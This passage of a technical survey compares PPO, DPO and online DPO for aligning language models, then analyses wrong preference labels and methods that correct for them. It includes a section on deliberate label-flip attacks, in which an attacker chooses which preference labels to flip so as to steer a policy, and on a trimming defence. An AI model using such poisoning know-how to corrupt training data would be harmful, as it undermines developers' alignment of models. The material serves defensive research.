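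*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* compares the two methods directly, using Llama-2-7B trained on Anthropic's conversations. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* gives the same figures, so they do not count as a second test. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. A reward model that was not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iterative DPO, which trains on new responses labelled by a learned reward, thus closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without any change to the DPO loss.

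In their safety experiment, offline DPO's results depended on its reference policy. The DPO policy gave safe answers 55% of the time when the reference had learned only from general instructions, and 72% of the time when it had also learned from the safe responses in the preference data. PPO exceeded 99% from either starting point. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but the answers were much less helpful than PPO's. Removing training pairs in which both responses were unsafe made DPO considerably more helpful and raised its safety rate to 81%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised the rate to 96%, but helpfulness fell sharply.

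PPO had its largest lead on competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of CodeContests problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after offline DPO. However, PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases. The result therefore supports reinforcement learning with an accurate reward, but does not show whether a score learned from human comparisons helps.

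PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, standard PPO with small batches lowered the share of solved problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, normalised updates and a slowly moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%. Researchers who compare DPO with a poorly tuned PPO could easily conclude that DPO is better.

The choice between PPO and DPO may matter less than the quality of the preference data. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found an 8% improvement from better preference data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. Shi and colleagues add that PPO's advantage in that work depended on a good reward model.

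### Why training on new responses helps

PPO and offline DPO differ in their loss, in the responses they train on and in whether a reward model labels those responses. Swamy and colleagues therefore trained two policies with the same DPO loss. They trained the first on the recorded human comparisons. For the second, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the starting policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the preferred and rejected responses. The starting model, number of training steps and all other settings were the same.

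Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, and it did so more than a second pass through the human comparisons. The reward model made this improvement possible even though it was trained only on data already used to train the policy.

This is puzzling because a reward model cannot add information to the comparisons it was trained on. Processing data can lose information about its source but cannot create any (the data processing inequality). Sampling new responses from the policy adds no human judgements either.

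Tang and others concluded in 2024, after ruling out other explanations, that feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful. Swamy and colleagues object that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it adds no information. But training can use the same information well or badly, which weakens the objection. In the example with three responses, a policy restricted to equal steps rises from 1.80 to about 1.96 if an exact reward model labels its current responses. The reward model adds no information to unlimited human comparisons, but the new samples focus the policy's limited capacity on the responses it now gives.

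Another proposed explanation is that offline DPO stays less reliably near the reference policy. This probably contributes, but Swamy and colleagues cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap. To test whether extra samples make training easier, they also added prompts from outside the preference data and had the reward model label the policy's responses to them. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate.

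A further experiment replaced the varied human data with summaries that all came from the starting policy and were labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from that policy only roughly matched offline DPO. This would be expected if the origin of the responses matters, because both methods were training on the starting policy's own summaries. Once offline DPO had changed the policy, a round of training with new responses again improved it.

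Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that summaries are easier to judge than to write. In their account, a network tends to find a simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward. Offline DPO has to search all policies, including many whose implicit rewards are needlessly complicated. This would explain how a reward model can help without adding information, even if it has the same architecture as the policy.

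Swamy and colleagues argue that judging summaries is easier than writing them. As evidence, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as models of the same size, and that much larger ones did no better. But Gao and colleagues, and later Raychev and colleagues, found that larger reward models or judges trained better policies. The policies in those two studies moved further under optimisation, so a large reward model may matter most when optimisation runs long enough to find the model's errors. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

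### What developers use

Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always fitted a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. They added that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are built for complex reasoning, also learned from their own responses through reinforcement learning. On tasks such as programming, tests can supply the reward, so that part of training doesn't need a learned score. Direct losses remain common in research and in open models, partly because they are less expensive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much. It recommends PPO mainly when the preference data cover few of the responses that matter, and DPO when the data are high-quality and diverse. Budgets and checkable tasks also influence developers' choices, so those choices are only weak evidence about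 learned scores.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start every policy from the same model, give every method the same human comparisons and use the DPO loss throughout, so that researchers could change one thing at a time.

| One set of runs | Other set of runs | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses, labels from a separate reward model | The current policy's responses, labels from the same reward model | The effect of on-policy data |
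| The current policy's responses, labels from a separate reward model | The current policy's responses, labels from a DPO policy's implicit reward | The effect of a separate score |
| Small reward model or policy | Large reward model or policy | The effect of model class |
| Labels from a learned score | New labels from people | The cost of the score's errors |

Swamy and colleagues made part of the second comparison. When they used DPO's implicit reward to pick the best of a DPO policy's own summaries, the win rate improved, but a separate reward model picked better ones. They were selecting among finished responses, and training a policy on the implicit reward's labels might produce a larger or smaller gain. If that policy gained as much as one trained with a separate reward model, on-policy data would explain most of the advantage, and developers could do without the extra model.

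The researchers would also have to compare policies at the same KL divergence and at several points in training, because overoptimisation could otherwise reverse their ranking. The final judgements would have to come from people, or from a gold model that was not used in training and does not share the reward model's architecture.

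## What wrong preference labels do to direct optimisation

New labels from people would remove the learned score's errors from such an experiment, but people also make errors, and DPO treats every recorded preference as correct. The harm a wrong label does and the chances of correcting it both depend on why it is wrong.

### Why a label can point the wrong way

Some labels favour the worse response without being mistakes. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose the worse response 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1, and DPO's loss already allows for this. Flips are errors beyond that expected rate. *Random flips* affect every pair with the same probability ε, as when annotators occasionally click the wrong button. *Feature-linked flips* occur mainly on pairs with some property, such as those in which the worse response is longer. *Deliberate flips* come from somebody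 who wants to change what the policy learns. Labels can also conflict because people *really disagree*. If 60% of users want concise answers and 40% want detailed ones, four labels in ten contradict the majority without being mistakes.

Agreement rates put an upper limit on the rate of random flips but don't determine it. If each annotator independently flips a label with probability ε, two annotators agree on at most 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs, and they agree that often only if everyone truly prefers the same response in each pair. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so their flip rate was at most 16% if their mistakes were independent. It was about 8% if 90% of people truly prefer the better response in each pair, and zero if only 84% do. Researchers usually test corrections for flipped labels with up to 30% of labels flipped, which is more than independent mistakes could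 have produced in that dataset.

The effect of flipped labels depends on which pairs they fall on, as well as how many there are. Suppose the preferred response is one unit more accurate in every pair, and one unit longer in half of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. DPO starts by giving every pair equal weight, so its first step follows the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, which is 1 for accuracy and 0 for length. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the averages become 0.4 and 0, so the policy still learns to be more accurate, but more weakly. If the same number of flips all fall on pairs in which the preferred response is shorter, the averages become 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy learns to favour length more than accuracy.

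### Random flips with unlimited data

If a share p of people truly prefer response A, random flips change the share of labels that favour A to

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If the true probability p of preferring one response is 90%, and a fraction ε = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, the labels favour that response with probability p′ = 74%. The implicit reward margin that best fits the labels then falls from log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The margin keeps its sign for any ε below one half, because p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

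The damage is then fairly mild. With β at 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, a policy trained with DPO would give the better response 74% of the time instead of 90%. Lowering β to 0.48 would raise this back to 90%.

However, a lower β can't restore every pair's margin at once, because flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones. At ε = 0.2, a 60% preference becomes 56%, and its margin falls by 40%. A 99% preference becomes 79%, and its margin falls by 71%. No margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The compressed margins are also no longer additive. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2, but after the flips the best-fitting margins for these pairs are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.99. No single reward function fits all three, so random flips make the Bradley–Terry model slightly wrong.

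### Flips in a finite dataset

With limited data, wrong labels cause trouble because of how DPO weights pairs during training. A pair's gradient weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, of the opposite label. If the policy has learned a margin of 3 in favour of the better response on some kind of pair, a correctly labelled pair of that kind has a weight of σ(−3), or 0.047. A flipped one has a weight of σ(3), or 0.953, which is about 20 times as large. With one flip for every nine correct labels, the nine correct pairs have a combined weight of 0.43, less than half that of the flipped pair.

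If the network had to treat all pairs of this kind alike, the two pulls would balance at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and the flipped labels would do no further harm. But a large network can tell individual pairs apart, so it can keep a margin of 3 or more on the correct pairs while memorising whatever distinguishes the flipped ones. As the correct pairs lose weight, this memorising makes up a larger share of training.

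Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *CompassDPO*. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for three passes through a safety dataset. A small share of the pairs in each batch came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out preferences stagnated or fell. They didn't know which labels were wrong, so the dominant pairs may have included many that were correctly labelled but hard.

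A reward model has the same weakness, because its loss weights pairs in the same way. But before the policy changes, developers can check the reward model against a small set of carefully labelled pairs, stop training it when its accuracy on them peaks, or average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble). In experiments by Coste and colleagues, ensembles helped most when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Developers can stop DPO early too, but accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor guide to policy quality in the 2024 summarisation experiments.

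### Rounding in DPPO

An and colleagues acknowledge that DPPO does not account for label noise, which they consider likely in human judgements, or for the confidence of its preference predictor. They left confidence out because the results were already good without it.

DPPO's rounding of each prediction to a definite label can actually help with random flips. If flips turn a 90% preference into 74% and the predictor learns this correctly, rounding produces the same label either way. On close calls it does harm, because an error of two percentage points in a prediction of 51% reverses the label. Suppose the policy is equally far from both segments. If DPPO weighted the two possible labels by 51% and 49%, their pulls would nearly cancel, leaving a net weight of 0.01. After rounding, the weight is 0.5. (This ignores the constant λ. The rounding rule as printed also has the labels the wrong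 way round, presumably by a slip, since a policy trained on it would copy the segments people rejected.)

The predictor must also learn from very few labels. With 100 labelled pairs and a flip rate of 0.2, about 20 labels are wrong, and what the predictor learns from them carries over to the unlabelled pairs on which the policy trains. The smoothness penalty should limit memorisation, but it was not designed to find wrong labels.

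### Two corrections that need the flip rate

Let m be a pair's implicit reward margin, counted as positive when the policy agrees with the label. DPO's loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, a standard technique for classifiers. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

For a single label, this loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. The policy therefore has a finite target even when every label on a pair agrees, much as it does with IPO. At ε = 0.1, a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 3 gets a slightly negative weight, so training reduces the margin. But if the label is flipped and the policy still favours the correct response by 3, the pair has a weight of 0.85, compared with 0.95 in DPO.

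Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and others proposed in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = ((1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)) / (1 − 2ε)

Its purpose is to match the clean DPO loss on average, and the algebra is short enough to check. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the loss is as written. With probability ε the label is flipped, and m and −m change places. In the average, ℓ(m) has the coefficient

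((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε) = 1

and ℓ(−m) has the coefficient

(−(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε) = 0

which leaves exactly ℓ(m), so the correction is unbiased.

The two methods sound alike, but they push in opposite directions. Because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m, the losses simplify to

conservative loss = ℓ(m) + εm

robust loss = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO penalises large margins, while robust DPO rewards them. In the example where flips turn a 90% preference into 74%, the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Robust DPO with the correct ε of 0.2 restores it to 2.20, but conservative DPO reduces it further, to 0.59. Conservative DPO guards against overconfidence in any one label, but it doesn't undo the effect of flips on the average.

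Robust DPO's loss is unbiased, but on a single label it has no minimum, because it keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2, a correct pair keeps a gradient weight of at least 0.33 however well the policy fits it, and a flipped pair's weight can reach 1.33. The opposing gradients cancel on average over many pairs of the same kind, but not when the network can fit each pair separately.

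Both methods also require the developer to supply ε, the label error rate. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, robust DPO corrects the 74% preference rate in the labels only to 80%. If the developer assumes 0.3, the target becomes 110%, which no policy can reach, so the margin grows without limit even with unlimited data. Overestimating ε in conservative DPO only shrinks the margins further.

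### Trusting low-loss pairs more

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), which Wu and others proposed in 2024, doesn't need a flip rate. It replaces the average loss with

−β′ log E[exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)]

where the average E is over the pairs in the data and β′ is a constant unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. The effect is to multiply each pair's gradient by exp(−ℓ(m)/β′), up to a common factor, so that pairs with a high loss count for less. With β′ at 1 this multiplier equals σ(m). In the example with margins of 3, the correct pair's weight becomes 0.047 × 0.953 and the flipped pair's 0.953 × 0.047, so the two now pull equally hard. As β′ grows, the method turns back into DPO.

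This formula assumes the best case, although its name suggests the worst. It is the lowest average loss that any reweighting of the pairs could achieve, after adding a penalty of β′ times the reweighting's KL divergence from the original data. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy already fits. This works if the policy is mostly right, but it also gives less weight to correct pairs that the policy has not learned yet. Developers have to guess or tune β′ instead of ε.

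Liu and colleagues' method, CompassDPO, makes similar adjustments within each batch. After the first 30% of training, it mixes some of the reversed loss into the few pairs whose labels the policy contradicts most strongly, with an average share of at most 0.3. It also lowers the highest 30% of losses in each batch towards a threshold. Neither step requires knowing the true flip rate, though the limit of 0.3 is in effect a guess about how many labels might be wrong.

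### Tests of the four corrections

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 response pairs labelled to show which response is safer. They flipped up to 30% of the training labels at random, trained Pythia-2.8B, and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the responses.

| Win rate | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 45.1% | 43.2% | 41.8% |
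| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 44.4% | 43.9% | 42.7% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 46.3% | 44.1% | 43.0% |
| IPO | 45.3% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

Dr. DPO and CompassDPO clearly outperform DPO at every flip rate. DPO's win rate fell by the fewest points between flip rates of 0% and 30%, mainly because preference training had raised it only slightly. The model without preference training had a win rate of 40.2%. With 30% of the labels wrong, DPO kept about 40% of its gain over that model, while Dr. DPO and CompassDPO kept about 75% of their much larger gains. Results from one of the two safety classifiers were similar. The share of responses it marked as unsafe rose from 57% to 69% with DPO, from 17% to 32% with Dr. DPO, and from 13% to 22% with CompassDPO.

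Most of robust DPO's lead over plain DPO existed before any labels were flipped, so it can't come only from correcting artificial flips. With no artificial flips, robust DPO beat plain DPO by 13 percentage points on Llama-3-8B, and conservative DPO trailed plain DPO by 10. The order was the same on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The robust and conservative methods must both have assumed a positive flip rate, since they are identical to DPO when ε is 0. Robust DPO may have been correcting mistakes in the original labels, which surely contain some. But the results are also what one would expect if the policies simply benefited from larger margins on these data, whether or not the labels were noisy. Comparing these methods with DPO at several values of β would help to separate the two explanations.

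Dr. DPO's advantage also depends on the data. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, mostly for general helpfulness. It won 50.3% of the time on average, no better than plain DPO.

### Correcting individual pairs

Conservative and robust DPO apply the same formula to every pair. Two methods from 2026 use the policy's own margins to estimate which labels are wrong.

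PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) divides each pair's training signal between three possibilities, that the label is correct, flipped or a tie. It first standardises the margin, z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins. The weights are then proportional to

correct: a₁ exp(z/τ)

flipped: a₂ exp(−z/τ)

tie: a₃ exp(−|z|/τ′)

where the constants a₁ to a₃ express initial expectations, and τ and τ′ set how quickly the weights respond to the evidence. The correct part trains with ℓ(m), the flipped part with ℓ(−m), and the tie part with a loss that pushes the margin towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO and brings in the corrections later, mainly for pairs where one possibility dominates.

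Because the formula subtracts the mean margin, it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, if the mean margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has z = −1. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.27 when 5% of the labels were flipped and 0.47 when 30% were, so it rose with the noise but was far above the true rate in both cases.

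Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and use the loss

−log(w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m))

RW-DPO gives each preference pair a weight w. At w = 1 the pair counts as it does in DPO, at w = ½ it has no effect, and at w = 0 its label is reversed. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. Without a penalty, the weights could adjust to discount or reverse any label that contradicted the policy, so RW-DPO adds one that rises as w falls below 1 and then levels off. It divides the margins by their typical spread but doesn't subtract the mean, so a pair keeps its full weight unless the policy contradicts the label by more than a set amount.

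A moderate reduction in w has a large effect on a pair's gradient weight. With the researchers' language-model settings and a typical spread of 1, a flipped pair that the policy contradicts by a margin of 3 gets a reliability of about 0.6 on the first update, which reduces its gradient weight from 0.95 under DPO to about 0.02.

Luo and colleagues compared both methods with DPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare each policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels. The figures are averages over three training runs.

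| Win rate against DPO with unflipped labels | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as expected, since it shrinks margins the flips have already shrunk. Robust DPO recovered part of the loss. Both pair-level methods held steady and at every flip rate beat DPO with the original labels.

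Cho and colleagues had reported bigger gains for PLC-DPO with the same base model, with results between 62% and 71% at flip rates of 5% to 30%. Those figures come from single training runs and the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, so each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts without artificial flips, their result was 52.5%, close to the result of the later test.

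Of the two methods, only RW-DPO found the wrong labels to any extent. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could see where each correction went. PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels, and flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of it. RW-DPO corrected only 3% to 5%, but between 26% and 51% of this fell on flipped pairs, about twice what chance would give. It lowered the weight of only 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 12% of the others, so at every flip rate at least half of the pairs it down-weighted had not been flipped.

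Since PLC-DPO achieved the same win rate with untargeted corrections, much of the benefit probably comes from limiting the influence of pairs that are hard for the policy to fit, whatever their labels. The gains without any artificial flips also suggest this. Cho and colleagues found better detection in their own test, with 20% of the labels flipped. A flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one in 73% of random comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That test measures the order of the weights, not their size, so the two results can both be right.

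### Flips that nobody can find

There is a limit to how well any method can find flips when each pair has only one label. Suppose a developer knew every true reward and had to decide whether a label was flipped, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error rate is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

where d is the true reward gap. This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. On a close call, a correct label often favours the worse response anyway, so a surprising label is weak evidence of a flip. At a flip rate of 10%, a label that contradicts a gap of 1 has only a 23% chance of being a flip. For a gap of 3 the chance is 69%, and for a gap of 5 it is 94%.

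Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs therefore requires gaps of at least about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, a gap at which only one person in 20,000 would choose the worse response, and many pairs in real datasets have smaller gaps.

Flips on close calls also do the least harm individually, because the two responses are almost equally good. Together, they affect the scale of the rewards. Clear-cut pairs show which features people value, but how strongly people value them can only be estimated from how often they choose the worse response in close calls. Undetected flips make people look less decisive than they are, so the policy moves less far from the reference than it should.

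The distinction between direction and scale matters a good deal in Luo and colleagues' simulations, where the true reward was a weighted sum of features. In the table, total error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the size of the true weights. Direction error is the angle between the estimated and true weights, in radians. The clear-cut flips affect only pairs with a reward gap of at least 3.5.

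| | Random flips, total error | Random flips, direction error | Feature-linked flips, direction error | Clear-cut flips, direction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

With random flips, every correction lowered the total error by more than a third but left the direction almost unchanged. The corrections mainly restored the scale, and a developer could get much of that effect by lowering β. The extra direction error remains because the flips destroyed information that no change to the loss can recover. An older method that puts a single flip rate for the whole dataset into the exact likelihood had a total error of 0.385, so weighting each pair separately added very little here.

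Separate weights were more useful when the flips were clear-cut. RW-DPO identified 95% of them, misidentified fewer than 1% of the correct labels as flips, and removed about four-fifths of the direction error that the flips had caused. This kind of correction can work well if annotators mostly make careless mistakes on easy pairs. However, the researchers tuned all the simulated methods on clean validation data, which developers often lack.

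### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose to flip the preference labels that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this for log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. A correctly labelled pair contributes −β σ(−m) v to the gradient, and after a flip it contributes β σ(m) v. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by βv at every stage of training.

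A defender can therefore calculate before training how much each flip could affect the gradient, without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest differences ‖v‖, and a softer version gives them less weight. If δ is the largest possible effect of one flip among the remaining N − K pairs, an attacker with K flips can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Trimming also discards correct labels, and the pairs with the largest differences may be the most informative.

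Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 48,000 labels (30%) flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest differences, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for the method, because it removes exactly those pairs. When the attacker chose flips to steer the policy towards a particular target, Trim-K reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. Both sides of that comparison included a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

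The defender must also know an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, training loses more good data than necessary. In tests with fewer flips, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The guarantees assume fixed features, whereas a language model learns its features during training.

### When the average label misleads

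Random flips leave most labels favouring the better response, but flips linked to a feature of the responses may reverse that majority for some pairs, even if they are rare overall. Suppose that 90% of careful readers prefer the better response in every pair, and that annotators' labels flip only when the worse response is longer, in 60% of cases. If the worse response is longer in a quarter of the pairs, the overall flip rate is only 15%. But just 42% of the labels in those pairs favour the better response, so the best-fitting margin is −0.32 and the policy learns to prefer the longer, worse answers.

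Robust DPO makes this error worse. With ε set to the correct overall error rate of 0.15, it assumes that the majority label is right and that noise has made the majority look smaller than it is, so it moves the margin from −0.32 to −0.47. Conservative DPO shrinks the margin to −0.22 instead, which does less harm but still has the wrong sign. The pair-level methods and Dr. DPO discount or reverse labels that contradict the policy. Once the policy favours longer answers, those are the labels of the annotators who chose the shorter, better answer.

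Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the flips fall on exactly those pairs that a wrong reward would rank differently from the true one, so the clear-cut labels fit the wrong reward perfectly. DPO learns something close to the wrong reward, and RW-DPO, which starts from the DPO policy, stays close to it too. Under the simplest version of their assumptions, flipping only 10% of the labels is enough to produce this when the wrong reward points 18 degrees away from the true one. In the simulations with feature-linked flips, RW-DPO had the lowest direction error of all the methods, but it removed only about 6% of the error that the flips had caused. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of PLC-DPO, whose margins can be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors.

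Genuine disagreement between users can cause a similar problem. If 60% of users want concise answers, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 0.2 acts as if 67% did, and at 0.3 as if 75% did. It treats the minority's preferences as noise and gives the majority more influence. PLC-DPO has a tie category for pairs without a clear winner, but the category's weight barely rises when people disagree. On MultiPref, which has several judgements per pair, the weight averaged 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous and 0.090 when they were divided.

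Extra votes don't help with feature-linked errors either. When flips are random and 74% of single labels favour the better response, a majority of five annotators picks that response 89% of the time. When only 42% of single labels favour it, the majority is right less often than a single annotator. Luo and colleagues mention FA-DPO, a method that predicts the chance of a flip from known properties of each pair. It can correct feature-linked errors only if its model of how they arise is accurate.

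Correcting errors linked to a feature therefore requires information from outside the labels. Developers could ask careful annotators to recheck 50 pairs in which the rejected response is the shorter one. In the example, they would find far more reversals than among other pairs, and could then relabel that group or collect better comparisons for it. This works equally well for DPO and for a reward model. A separate reward model makes these errors somewhat easier to find, because developers can pad a response without improving it and see whether its score rises before they train a policy. They still have to suspect length, or whichever feature is responsible, before they can test for it.
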